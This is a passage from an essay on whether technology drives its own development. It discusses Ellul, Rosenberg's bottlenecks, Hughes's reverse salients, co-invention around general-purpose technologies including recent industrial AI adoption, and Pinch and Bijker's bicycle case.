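Ellul's personifications can then be put in ordinary terms. "Technique selects the most efficient method" would mean that firms, armies and ministries with less efficient methods tend to lose out, so efficient methods spread whoever is in charge. His later book supports this reading, since he says there that a giant automated factory "is not alive in any way" and cannot run without responsible staff, and that people desire society's adaptation to technology. Hanks and Hanks make a similar point about particular inventions, arguing that the personal computer industry did not have to grow up around San Jose, but that the wider system favoured technical development somewhere. Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, defends the stronger view that technology is a self-referential system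 independent of human beings and of society's other systems.

The translation removes the imaginary agent, but it leaves open whether people could change the pattern. Winner retells a conversation among captured German physicists after the bombing of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg told the others that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later. This is a good reason to think that Hahn could not have prevented the discovery by refusing to work on it, but it doesn't show that a refusal by all the physicists, or by the governments that paid for the bomb, would have failed. In 1974 and 1975 molecular biologists agreed to suspend part of their research on DNA, which shows that a whole field can stop, but they soon resumed after deciding that existing safeguards were adequate.

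Governments also influence which technologies appear, which is hard to reconcile with Ellul's statement that the preceding technical situation "alone is determinative". Elwell's 2026 chapter on Ellul, also called *The Technological System*, criticizes him for playing down this influence. The Allied armies' need for artillery calculations drove the early development of the computer, and the US Department of Defense built the network that became the internet. Existing electronics made both possible, but military priorities helped determine what engineers built with them.

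Ellul's position is less fatalistic than his language. In a warning to American readers, which Winner quotes, he says that events will take the course he describes "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". His theory is therefore a conditional forecast, in which people could redirect technical progress but are not doing so. This claim is weaker than reading 4 and easier to defend. It also allows for a response like that of the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who shared Ellul's concern about technology's threat to human self-determination but called for democratic self-limitation (Nikoletos, 2024, *Cornelius Castoriadis and Jacques Ellul on the dilemmas of technical autonomy*).

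### Roden: self-augmentation without fixed values

The philosopher David Roden's *In and Out of Control* keeps only part of Ellul's theory. Roden credits Ellul with a naturalistic account of technical autonomy, one that explains it by ordinary conditions in modern societies. He contrasts this with Martin Heidegger's view that modern technology displaces other ways of relating to Being. Roden divides Ellul's theory into a claim that the essence of technique is efficiency and an account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous.

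Roden argues that the two parts conflict because the account of autonomy requires that people can replicate a technique in different contexts, which is incompatible with technique having a fixed essence. Ellul's own example of operational research illustrates this kind of replication. Analysts developed it for military decisions, and others soon applied it to decisions of every kind. The same methods can help plan a bombing campaign or shorten a hospital queue, but an efficient result means something different in each case.

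Roden therefore rebuilds the theory around replication, using Jacques Derrida's idea of iterability, the capacity of a sign to be repeated in new contexts. In this version, techniques spread because people can repeat them elsewhere, and researchers can study the particular mechanisms by which they spread. Roden concludes that technical processes may be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, much as Ellul says, but that there are no grounds for thinking they prescribe any particular values.

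This removes Ellul's reason for expecting efficiency to drive out every other value. It doesn't make the process easier to control, because techniques could spread beyond anyone's control while serving many different purposes. Roden's argument makes such uncontrolled spread plausible but doesn't show that it is happening. Showing that would require checking whether people who tried to restrict particular techniques failed.

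## Economic historians: bottlenecks and supporting technologies

Ellul holds that the existing state of technique alone determines what comes next. Rosenberg makes a smaller claim and supports it in much more detail. In a 1969 paper, he argues that people invent for profit, but that the machines they already use largely determine which problems they try to solve. In this sense he calls technology "cumulative and self-generating". He distinguishes this from the determinist view that technology explains social, economic and political change.

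### Why profit doesn't pick the problem

The paper starts from a dispute among economists. John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* that when labour becomes more expensive relative to capital, inventors look for ways to save labour. W. E. G. Salter and others objected that a competitive firm wants to cut its total costs. Saving £100 on coal is worth as much to it as saving £100 on wages, however high wages are. If Salter was right, prices give the firm no reason to look for one kind of saving rather than another.

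Rosenberg agrees that profit is the ultimate incentive. But firms always want to cut costs, so that wish can't explain why engineers worked on a particular problem in 1900 and not in 1880. No firm can search in every direction. Most managers need results fairly soon and have to work with the plant they already own, so they look for whatever is holding it back most. In a complicated process with many connected parts, the worst constraint is often obvious to anyone who works with it. Rosenberg believes that people spend a large part of their search for better techniques on such problems, though he gives no figure.

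### Looms, cylinders and bicycle hubs

The standard example comes from the eighteenth-century English cotton industry. John Kay's flying shuttle let weavers work faster, so they needed more yarn than spinners could supply. Inventors responded with spinning machines, which eventually produced more yarn than the weavers could use. Edmund Cartwright's power loom dealt with that shortage of weaving capacity.

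Each improvement made the next one attractive because the slower stage limited the output of cloth. If spinners can supply yarn for *s* yards of cloth a day and weavers can weave *w* yards, output is min(*s*, *w*). Suppose both are 10. If weavers double their speed, output stays at 10. If spinners then become five times as fast, output rises to 20, and weaving becomes the slower stage.

James Watt's steam engine needed a cylinder that existing tools could not bore accurately enough. A loosely fitting piston did little harm in Thomas Newcomen's earlier engine, but Watt's would not work properly without a close fit. Watt had no accurate boring machine, so his first cylinder was a piece of tin hammered against a hardwood block, with felt, paper and oiled rags stuffed into the gaps around the piston. The supporting technology was John Wilkinson's boring mill, which could cut a cylinder accurately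 enough. Rosenberg dates the engine's commercial success from the mill's use, and suggests that a machinery industry able to meet such needs may have been the key to successful industrialization.

Bicycle makers met an imbalance between two steps in making a single part, the wheel hub. In the early 1890s they began to shape the outside of hubs with forming tools, which manufacturers had previously used on soft metal items such as the caps of salt and pepper boxes. These tools worked faster than ordinary drills could bore out the inside. The makers solved the problem with the oil-tube drill, which has a channel that carries oil to its point. The oil cools and lubricates the cutting edges and clears away the chips, so the drill can work faster.

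Gunmakers had already used oil-tube drills on gun barrels, so the imbalance led bicycle makers to adopt an existing tool. A bicycle factory could also have bought more ordinary drills, just as a weaver short of yarn could have paid more spinners. An imbalance therefore gives people a reason to invent only if adding capacity would cost more than finding a better method.

### High-speed steel

Rosenberg's most detailed case begins with the steel used in cutting tools. Friction heats a tool's edge as it cuts metal, and the older tool steels softened above about 350°F. Frederick W. Taylor and his associates developed an alloy with tungsten, vanadium and chromium that stayed hard up to about 1,100°F. At the Paris Exposition of 1900 they showed it taking heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the previous maximum for such cuts in hard material had been 18 to 22 feet.

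Factories couldn't use these speeds on their existing lathes, which shook under the strain and couldn't drive their other parts fast enough. Over the next decade engineers redesigned almost the whole machine. They made the beds and slides heavier, strengthened the mechanism that moves the tool along the work, and fitted wider belts. They also replaced the cone pulley, a crude way of changing speed, with gears that an operator could shift with a lever.

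The new machines were useful for many jobs besides the one that had prompted the redesign. Rosenberg calls this "over-shooting", and notes that the size of a discovery need not match the size of the problem that led to it. Sometimes the cutter was the weak part, as when A. L. De Leeuw of the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company found that milling cutters gave out before the machines driving them reached full power. The company designed a new cutter that removed 50% more metal per horsepower.

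### Strikes, wars and lawsuits

Much of Rosenberg's paper concerns pressures that didn't come from technology. In 1825 Manchester cotton manufacturers, facing a strike by skilled spinners, asked the engineer Richard Roberts for help, and he invented a spinning machine that largely worked by itself. William Fairbairn developed a riveting machine when his boilermakers went on strike. He reported that with it, two men and a boy could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day.

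Interrupted supplies had similar effects. During the First World War the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, and the Germans perfected a process for fixing nitrogen from the air. Legal obstacles could also redirect inventors. Watt devised gears to turn the back-and-forth motion of his engine into rotation because he feared that James Pickard's patent covered the simpler crank. A Swedish law against polluting streams led pulp makers to find uses for their waste liquor, which gave them an advantage over Canadian and American competitors. Alfred Nobel's dynamite owed much to accidents in which nitroglycerin shipments exploded on trains and at sea.

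All these people faced an urgent and specific problem, much like a manufacturer whose drills were too slow. So when inventors concentrate on one problem, we can't conclude that earlier technology created it. Often the causes are mixed. A war led to the Bessemer process for making steel, and technical imbalances determined much of the later course of events. The Crimean War turned Henry Bessemer's attention to artillery, and he designed a gun that fired a heavier projectile. Ordinary cast iron was too weak for the gun, so he looked for a better metal and developed his steelmaking process. But the bottom of the converter, the vessel that held the molten metal, wore out after one to three uses, and workers had to let the converter cool before climbing in to repair it. Alexander Holley solved this problem with a removable bottom.

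The evidence for some of these pressures is fairly direct, since Bessemer and Fairbairn both described what led them to invent. But they wrote long afterwards, and an employer who had replaced strikers with machines had a motive for blaming the strike. Rosenberg doesn't estimate how many inventions came from technical imbalances and how many from labour disputes, wars or laws. His cases show that existing technology is one source of demand for new technology, but not whether it is the largest, as reading 2 suggests it is.

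### Reverse salients in electric power

The historian Thomas Hughes developed a similar idea, the *reverse salient*, while studying electricity. A reverse salient is a missing or inadequate component that holds back a growing system. Hughes devotes a chapter to it in *Networks of power* (1983). In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he explains that the term came from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun. He preferred it to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid, because a technological system advances unevenly along a whole front. The lagging component may also be an organization or a law.

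Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008) summarize Hughes's best-known case, Edison's direct-current system, in *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*. The system distributed electricity at low voltage, so sending it any distance was expensive. Power equals voltage times current, while the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. At a tenth of the voltage, the same power needs ten times the current and loses a hundred times as much in the same wire. Edison could reduce the loss with thicker wires, but copper was costly. He tried storage batteries, different arrangements of generators, and a three-wire layout that used less copper. These helped, but long-distance supply remained too expensive.

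Alternating current removed the difficulty, because a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for customers. It replaced Edison's system instead of repairing it. Engineers then needed a good motor that ran on alternating current. Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?* recounts that five inventors in the United States, Germany and Sweden, including Nikola Tesla, patented suitable motors and generators at almost the same time.

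This near-coincidence is better evidence than a story about one inventor, who might have chosen the problem on a whim. It suggests that people who knew the field could easily see the gap in the system. Ellul uses simultaneous discoveries to argue that individuals hardly matter, but the five patents support only the narrower point that several people could see the same problem and had the means to solve it.

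An obvious problem can go unsolved for political reasons. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) reports that early in the twentieth century Chicago had a single electricity system with several large power stations, while greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. British engineers were as competent as American ones, and they knew what was wrong. But from 1882 Parliament had passed laws that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local governments, which wanted the power to regulate it or take it over. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) adds that London's industrial development suffered as a result. The British put up with an inefficient system for years because they valued local government, which counts against reading 4.

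Hughes also limits what reverse salients can explain. In the 1985 interview he distinguishes conservative inventions, which tend to correct weak points in an established system, from radical ones, which tend to start new systems. The distinction isn't clean, since alternating current did both. But an account based on lagging parts will generally explain the redesign of the lathe better than the invention of the first one.

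### How a sequence ends

If every correction restored the balance exactly, a technical sequence would soon stop. In a machine with ten parts, improving one part could require improvements to at most nine others. The sequence can continue only if some corrections overshoot, as the spinning machines did, or if somebody makes a new improvement for another reason. Hughes similarly says that opportunities for invention disappear once a system is in equilibrium but keep appearing as long as people keep improving it.

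Sperry's gyrocompass shows how improvements can disturb a system that worked well. When shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, the resulting magnetic fields made ships' compasses unreliable. Longer-range guns made the errors more serious. Elmer Sperry and other inventors responded with a compass that depends on the earth's rotation instead of its magnetism. Although earlier technology created the need for this compass, governments in an arms race helped pay for its development.

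In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) describes a similar chain within a single invention. A jet engine's compressor, for example, needs another system to keep the compressed air from surging backwards. Inventors work through each problem and its subproblems until they reach ones they can solve with available means, so the chain ends if the invention succeeds.

A sequence can also end because customers don't want more of the final product. If nobody had wanted more cloth, faster looms would have let weavers finish earlier without creating a need for more yarn. The demand that Rosenberg's imbalances create is therefore derived demand.

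### Bottlenecks that nobody solved

Rosenberg concedes that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". One reason is selection. Suppose engineers in some industry noticed 100 bottlenecks and solved 20 of them. Historians would find patents, machines and memoirs for those 20, and much less for the other 80. Almost every story they told would end with an invention, even though most of the bottlenecks had led to none.

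Rosenberg mentions one failure in a footnote. In the sixteenth century, armourers tried to protect soldiers against firearms by making armour thicker. A suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed more than 100 pounds without the leg pieces. By the mid-seventeenth century, infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. Warships could carry much more weight, and the race between guns and armour continued at sea. One British ship of 1881 had plates 24 inches thick in places.

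Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, offered another example at a 2016 discussion of Rosenberg's work, which Teece published as *Roundtable discussion Nathan Rosenberg Memorial Issue*. Arrow recalled that in the 1900s about a third of American car manufacturers made electric cars, which were quieter and smoother than petrol ones and didn't need cranking. But their batteries ran down too soon. Everyone knew about this problem for a century, and a better battery would have had a large market, so Arrow concluded that people didn't know how to make one. Much of the early progress came from firms outside the car industry that had a different need, and the lithium-ion batteries that later made long-range electric cars practical first sold in portable electronics.

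Hindsight is a further difficulty, because once somebody has improved a component, it is easy to describe the old version as the bottleneck. A fair test would identify the lagging parts before anyone improved them, then compare how much inventive effort went into those parts and into the rest. It would also have to account for how difficult each part was to improve, since a difficult part can lag even when inventors have not neglected it.

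### Measuring the lag

Dedehayir and Mäkinen provide one part of such a test, a way to measure how far one component trails another. They compared the performance of computer games with the performance of central processors and graphics processors from 1996 to 2006. Games trailed both throughout. The gap with central processors reached 2,300 megahertz before gradually narrowing, while the gap with graphics processors kept growing.

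The graphics gap widened for over a decade, which suggests that lagging parts don't reliably attract enough invention to catch up. But the study measures performance, not effort, so game developers may have worked very hard while chip makers improved their products even faster. The developers also had a commercial reason to stay behind, since a game that runs only on the newest chips has few potential buyers, so the gap may not have been a bottleneck that anyone wanted to remove.

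Patent counts come closer to measuring effort, but a cluster of patents around a lagging part would not prove that the lag had drawn inventors to it. Inventors may crowd into a field partly because others are already there. Invention & Technology reports that American patents for arc lighting rose from 8 in 1878 to 62 in 1882. Sperry, then a beginner of about twenty, chose to work on arc lighting and studied other inventors' patent claims to find problems he could solve. Others who followed the patent news could also see where their rivals were concentrating.

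## General-purpose technologies and the inventions their users must add

Rosenberg and Hughes traced needs within one machine or one electricity system. A general-purpose technology, such as the electric motor or the computer, creates needs in many industries, and different people have to meet them in each. A faster computer does little for a bank until somebody writes banking software for it and changes what the clerks do. Much of this additional work, called co-invention, is training and reorganization, so it counts as new technology only in the broad sense of the word. It is often done late and sometimes never done.

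### Why each side waits for the other

The standard model comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the Journal of Econometrics published in 1995. A supplier chooses the quality *z* of a core technology, such as a computer chip. Each user industry chooses an amount of co-invention, *T*, to maximize

Π(w, z, T) − C(T)

where w is the price of the chip, Π is the industry's profit before it pays for co-invention, and C is the cost of co-invention. The key assumption is that ∂²Π/∂z∂T > 0, which means that a better chip makes additional co-invention more profitable. The reverse also holds, because industries that have co-invented more will buy more chips or pay more for good ones, so the supplier gains more from improving them.

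A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a better chip would cost 90 to develop, and ten industries could use it if each spent 7 on adapting its products and methods. Each industry's use would create a gain of 20, which it would share with the supplier. Neither investment is worth anything without the other. The gains would total 200 and the costs 160, so the project is worth doing.

Let *s* be the share of the gain that the supplier collects through the price of the chip. An industry will co-invent only if (1 − s) × 20 is more than 7. The supplier will develop the chip only if s × 20 × n is more than 90, where n is the number of industries that co-invent.

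| Supplier's share | Each industry keeps (cost: 7) | Supplier collects from ten industries (cost: 90) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 14 | 60 | The supplier doesn't develop the chip |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | Both sides can profit |
| 70% | 6 | 140 | The industries don't co-invent |

The project can fail even at 50%. If only eight industries co-invent, the supplier collects 80 and loses money. An industry that expects two others to hold back should therefore hold back too, since its spending would be wasted without the chip.

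Even if the project goes ahead, both sides invest too little. Suppose the supplier could spend another 6 on a feature that would add 10 to the total gain. It would collect only 5 of that, with the rest going to the other side, so it leaves the feature out. For the same reason, an industry would turn down extra training that costs 6 and adds 10. These decisions also reinforce each other, because a worse chip makes co-invention less profitable, and less co-invention reduces the profit from improving the chip.

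The two sides could try to share the costs by contract, but contracts are hard to write for inventions that nobody has made yet, especially with hundreds of firms in unfamiliar industries. A large early customer can help by promising to buy, as the American armed forces did for semiconductors.

The model complicates Arthur's idea of an opportunity niche, because whether a technical need is also a niche depends partly on how people divide the proceeds. In the example, meeting the need would create 40 more in value than it costs, but at a share of 30% or 70% no one who has to invest first can count on a profit.

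### Why big computer users kept their mainframes

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, studied a core technology that users were slow to adopt even though it was already on sale. For decades large organizations had run their accounts, cash machines and reservations on mainframes (large central computers). Mainframes were powerful, but staff found them hard to use and change. In the late 1980s client/server computing offered an alternative, in which personal computers (the clients) would handle data entry and simple analysis while more powerful machines (the servers) managed the databases.

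Mainframe makers soon suffered steep falls in sales, profits and market value, but their customers were much slower to move away from mainframes. Even as corporate data centres installed servers, their total mainframe capacity continued to grow, though at a lower rate.

To find out why, Bresnahan and Greenstein used annual surveys by the market research firm Computer Intelligence Infocorp. Their sample had 12,545 sites in 1989, close to 60% of large-system users in the United States. They recorded what software each site ran in 1989, just before the change began, and followed the sites through 1994 to see when they adopted servers and when they removed their last mainframe.

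The competing explanations made different predictions about which sites would be slow:

- If computer makers had locked their customers in, sites with a lot of proprietary software should have moved last.
- If computing departments were obstructing the change to protect their own position, sites with powerful departments should have moved last.
- If the benefits of the new system determined the timing, the most complicated sites should have moved *first*, because they were the most dissatisfied with what they had.
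- If co-invention costs determined it, the most complicated sites should have moved last, because they had the most to redesign.

The evidence supported the explanation based on co-invention costs. Bresnahan and Greenstein rejected lock-in and obstruction, as well as the very optimistic and very sceptical views of the new technology's value. Sites with complex or unusual applications faced high costs of change, and ready-made software did little to reduce them. A network of cash machines, for instance, is part of the service a bank sells, so the bank's engineers can't experiment with it freely. Scientific calculation was much easier to move, and most of it had left the mainframe years earlier. Hardware had historically taken only a fifth to a quarter of a typical computer centre's budget, so cheaper machines could remove only a small part of the cost.

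Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred the cost of co-invention from the kinds of software a site used, but some of these clues are ambiguous. A site that wrote much of its own software might have had unusual needs or a powerful computing department, and the researchers relied partly on interviews to decide which. The sample also leaves out organizations that never had a mainframe and so had no old system to convert. The study therefore provides strong evidence about established users but little about newcomers.

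Co-invention is also risky. Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption*, a 2025 column on research by Bresnahan, Greenstein and Pai-Ling Yin, distinguishes incremental co-invention, such as a newspaper's website, from novel co-invention, such as Netflix's streaming service. The researchers classified 2,400 leading websites and smartphone apps from 2013. Incremental projects were very common but produced only about 6% of the value. Most novel projects failed, and a few very large successes produced nearly all the remaining value. Four media and entertainment industries, together with retail, received 97% of the value from novel projects, while most of manufacturing and health care received almost none. Those industries also had access to the internet and smartphones, so access to the core technology was not enough to produce large returns.

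### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David described an earlier delay of this kind. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and took about two more decades to reach half. Many early users replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because managers could then use single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity grew rapidly in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations. Part of the delay was sensible, since a firm with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to scrap it.

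*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* turns this pattern into a general model of growth. Each new general-purpose technology prompts investment in complementary inputs. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall until enough of these inputs exist, and faster growth comes only in the next phase.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that some of the early slump may be a measurement error. For example, a firm's 100 employees might make 100 units a year. One year the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around new software, and output falls to 90. Statisticians still count 100 employees but don't count the redesign as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year all 100 employees return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, partly because the statisticians also left the redesign out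 of the firm's capital. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are building intangible assets like this one and overstate it later. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises, like a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for intangibles tied to computer hardware and software, total factor productivity in the United States (output relative to all measured inputs) was 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017. In the working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the difference at 11.3% for the end of 2004.

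These estimates depend on share prices. If investors value a company at three dollars more for each extra dollar of software it owns, the method attributes the other two dollars to unrecorded assets such as training and redesigned work. But investors may also pay more for a company because it has little competition, and well-run companies may buy more software. The method can therefore count the value of market power or good management as co-invention.

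### The same technology in five countries

*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan from 2006 to 2020. Productivity had slowed in all five countries, and unrecorded investment might have explained the slowdown in each.

It explained much less outside the United States. Official figures understated American productivity growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, with the largest gap in 2019. Software accounted for up to 1.4 points, and research and development for at most 0.4. For Germany and the United Kingdom, the software effect stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period. The British figures did show a J-curve for organizational capital, with a gap of up to 0.8 points that later reversed. The French and Japanese curves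 were nearly flat.

Firms in all five countries could buy much the same computers and software, so the need to reorganize around them existed everywhere. Bounfour and colleagues conclude that firms in continental Europe and Japan were more reluctant to pay for that reorganization. If they are right, firms can buy a general-purpose technology and leave many of the needs it creates unmet for years, with slower growth as a result. That would count against any version of reading 4 on which people must supply whatever a technology needs.

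The evidence has some weaknesses. Bounfour and colleagues had no software figures for individual companies, so they estimated each company's software from its industry's average. They also used the five-country average in place of any country's estimate that implied investors valued an asset at less than its cost, though they report that a different treatment did not change the conclusions. Some low figures may reflect Japanese firms' heavy use of custom-made software, which could require less retraining because its makers have already fitted it to the work.

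The American curve had not turned upward by 2020, so the study found only the descending part of the J for the United States. American labour productivity has grown 2.1% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Bounfour and colleagues take this faster growth as the expected recovery, but the period also includes a pandemic and large changes in employment.

### How American factories adjusted to AI

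Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has the main features of a general-purpose technology. It is spreading widely, keeps improving, and has led to further inventions. But their best-known examples, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's copilots and Anthropic's Claude Code, come from AI developers and software companies. These examples show less about what a hospital or a machine shop has had to change to use AI.

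The best evidence on users comes from American manufacturing. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants and finds that only 22.8% used any AI in 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the obstacles plant managers mentioned. About 43% mentioned cost, 28% had trouble finding a use for AI, 12% pointed to a lack of expertise at the plant, and 9% to employees' attitudes.

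The 2025 study also found that plants with AI use one standard deviation higher than otherwise similar plants had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A second method, designed to separate cause from effect, compared plants that reported a lack of AI expertise with plants that didn't, and estimated a loss of about 44%. That figure applies to plants whose use of AI depended on having such expertise, and McElheran and colleagues don't regard it as typical.

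The study found signs of real disruption, so the losses were not just measurement errors. Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Older plants did worst. They also dropped management routines that had worked well, a category that includes setting production targets and regularly reviewing performance, and this accounted for roughly half of their productivity loss. Adopting a new technology can therefore damage the organizational inventions that made the old one profitable.

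Adopters that survived did better later. Among younger plants, those with more AI had about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. McElheran and colleagues also estimate that plants without AI were 40% more productive per worker if their firm used it elsewhere. That estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that one plant can bear the cost of learning while its sister plants share the benefit. A company that owns all the plants has a reason to pay for the learning, whereas separate companies would face the same problem as the chip maker and its customers.

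These plants were using systems such as machine vision and sales forecasting before ChatGPT existed. The adjustment may be easier now because Claude Code can write and test software, which should make the custom programs that delayed the move from mainframes much cheaper. Businesses still have to decide who will do which job and who will check the AI's output. MIT Sloan quotes McElheran as saying that AI "isn't plug-and-play" because it requires changes throughout the business.

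### Where the AI money goes

American firms are spending much more on AI, but the amounts vary widely. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked executives in March 2026 about all AI spending, including software, hardware, training and technical support. Firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025, and executives expected that to rise to $2,068 in 2026, or about $280 billion across the private sector. More than half of the firms expected to spend $200 per employee or less in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Manufacturers expected to spend nearly $900 per employee.

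Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing what AI spending buys. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, they asked financial executives how they expected to divide theirs in 2026, and received 183 answers.

| Share of AI spending | Firms with under 500 employees | Larger firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriptions, services and training | 64% | 55% |
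| Developing or customizing their own AI systems | 24% | 31% |
| Hardware | 7% | 13% |

These figures don't separate spending on technology from spending on people, because training shares a category with subscriptions. Hardware is clearly a small part of the total. Between a quarter and a third goes to developing firms' own systems, which is co-invention in software. Training could account for anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. Reorganization has no category, and much of its cost is the time managers and staff spend working out new routines, which firms are unlikely to include in an AI budget. The surveys therefore probably understate what firms spend on people and organization, though by how much is unclear from the data. Bounfour and colleagues cite OECD work that puts AI-related skills as the largest part of AI investment, though their own company data could not capture this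 spending.

Many firms seem to spend too little on training their workers. Among firms that had not invested in AI by late 2025, Baslandze and colleagues found that 36% gave an untrained workforce as a reason, nearly as many as the 42% who thought the technology immature. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports research by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, who found that an extra percentage point of spending on training increased AI's effect on productivity by 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for an extra point on software and data. These figures are for additional spending, so they don't show how much firms now spend on each. If training does bring a larger return, firms may still neglect it because employees who learn to use AI well can take that skill to a competitor, and the firm that paid for the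 training gets nothing back.

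## The case that human wants come first

Scholars who think human wants come first argue that people decide which inventions to take up and what counts as a problem with them, so a device has technical needs only because somebody wants what it does. They are therefore not surprised when firms buy computers and then decline to reorganize around them. The main difficulty for this view is that people learn many of their wants from things already on sale.

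### The car before people needed it

The historian George Basalla rejects the belief that people invent to meet basic needs such as food, shelter and defence. He draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who defined technology as the production of the superfluous. Other animals live without fire or tools, and Ortega thought early humans could have done so too. Rapp (1999) explains in *Material and Cultural Aspects of Technology* that Ortega took biological needs for granted and ranked them below cultural values.

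The car is one of Basalla's examples of an invention that came before the need for it. In the 1890s horses were not scarce, and there was no widespread demand for something to replace them. For about ten years after 1895 the car was a toy for the rich, and the need for motor transport developed after people had cars.

Chicago's records fit the slow start. According to Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business*, the city had 377 registered cars in 1900. By 1916 it had 65,651, but still had 46,662 horse-drawn vehicles.

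Public enthusiasm grew much faster than ownership. Flink reports in *The Car Culture* (1975) that by 1905 the New York car show was the country's leading industrial exhibit, and that by 1907 people commonly called the car a necessity. Yet in 1910 the United States had 458,500 registered cars, about one for every 200 people, so most people's daily lives can't have depended on owning one. *The Road to Autopia*, an essay on the car and American cities, traces that dependence to the later growth of metropolitan regions organized around car travel.

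Basalla does overstate the lack of an earlier need for the car. American Heritage's *Urban Pollution* describes how writers at the start of the twentieth century blamed horses for noise, bad smells and unhealthy air. Their complaints weaken his claim but support the wider case that human wants come first, because people wanted cleaner and quieter streets regardless of which machine provided them.

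The plaything story gives that case only limited support. If people came to need cars only because they had them, the car helped create the want, which is close to Arthur's position. The bicycle also contributed to the early enthusiasm, since it had already given people the idea of making long journeys by road, according to *The Automobile*, a set of Clemson University history notes. Still, nobody needed refineries or repair shops for cars until some people had decided that driving was fun, and no technical requirement made them think so.

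Early buyers could choose between steam, electric and petrol cars, but their tastes alone didn't decide which succeeded. Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?* explains that the petrol engine needed a clutch and a gearbox, which Émile Levassor supplied in 1891 in a form he called brutal. Steam cars could do without these, but they needed a different supporting technology that engineers never developed satisfactorily. As a result, nobody could fully satisfy buyers who preferred steam.

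The metallurgist and historian Cyril Stanley Smith made a broader version of Basalla's argument. Jane Jacobs, in *Necessity not the mother of invention*, reports Smith's view that invention begins in curiosity, especially about beauty, and that people apply the results to practical needs later. People hammered copper into beads long before they made useful knives from it, and the oldest wheels Smith knew of were parts of toys. The wheels are weak evidence because a small clay toy can survive in the ground for thousands of years, while a wooden cart rots.

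Wheeled toys from ancient Mexico are more informative. The people who made them plainly understood wheels but didn't use them for transport, partly because they had no suitable draught animals and much of the land was too rough for carts. The toys support Basalla's claim that having an invention doesn't create a need for it, but culture alone doesn't explain why these people didn't use wheels for transport.

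### One bicycle, several problems

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argue that people decide what is wrong with a machine. Their approach is called the social construction of technology, and their main example is the bicycle.

The standard bicycle of the 1870s had pedals fixed directly to a very large front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so a bigger wheel made the bicycle faster. A 54-inch wheel carried the rider about 14 feet per turn, but the rider sat high above the road and was liable to go over the handlebars.

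Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle partly because it was dangerous and let them show off. Many women and older men thought they couldn't ride it safely, and it was also awkward for women in long skirts. Pinch and Bijker call such groups *relevant social groups*, and they use the term *interpretative flexibility* to mean that one object can be a success to one group and a failure to another. Makers responded to the different complaints with tricycles, smaller front wheels, saddles set further back and, eventually, the low "safety" bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel.

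John Dunlop's air-filled tyre, patented in 1888, shows how a disagreement of this kind can end. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists didn't regard as a problem. When riders with air tyres began to win races, the racers adopted the tyre for speed rather than comfort. Pinch and Bijker call this "closure by redefinition of the problem".

The bicycle case adds to Rosenberg's account of technical imbalances by showing that a part lags only in relation to a goal. Makers of bicycle hubs all wanted to produce more hubs per hour, so they could see which tool was holding them back. Riders had no such common goal, and when people disagree about the goal, they can't work out which part to improve by examining the machine alone.

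But a group that sees a problem can't always get the solution it wants. To match the 54-inch wheel, a bicycle with 30-inch wheels needs a drive that turns the wheel 1.8 times for each turn of the pedals. Older riders might have wanted a low, fast bicycle for years before makers could supply a chain good enough to drive one.

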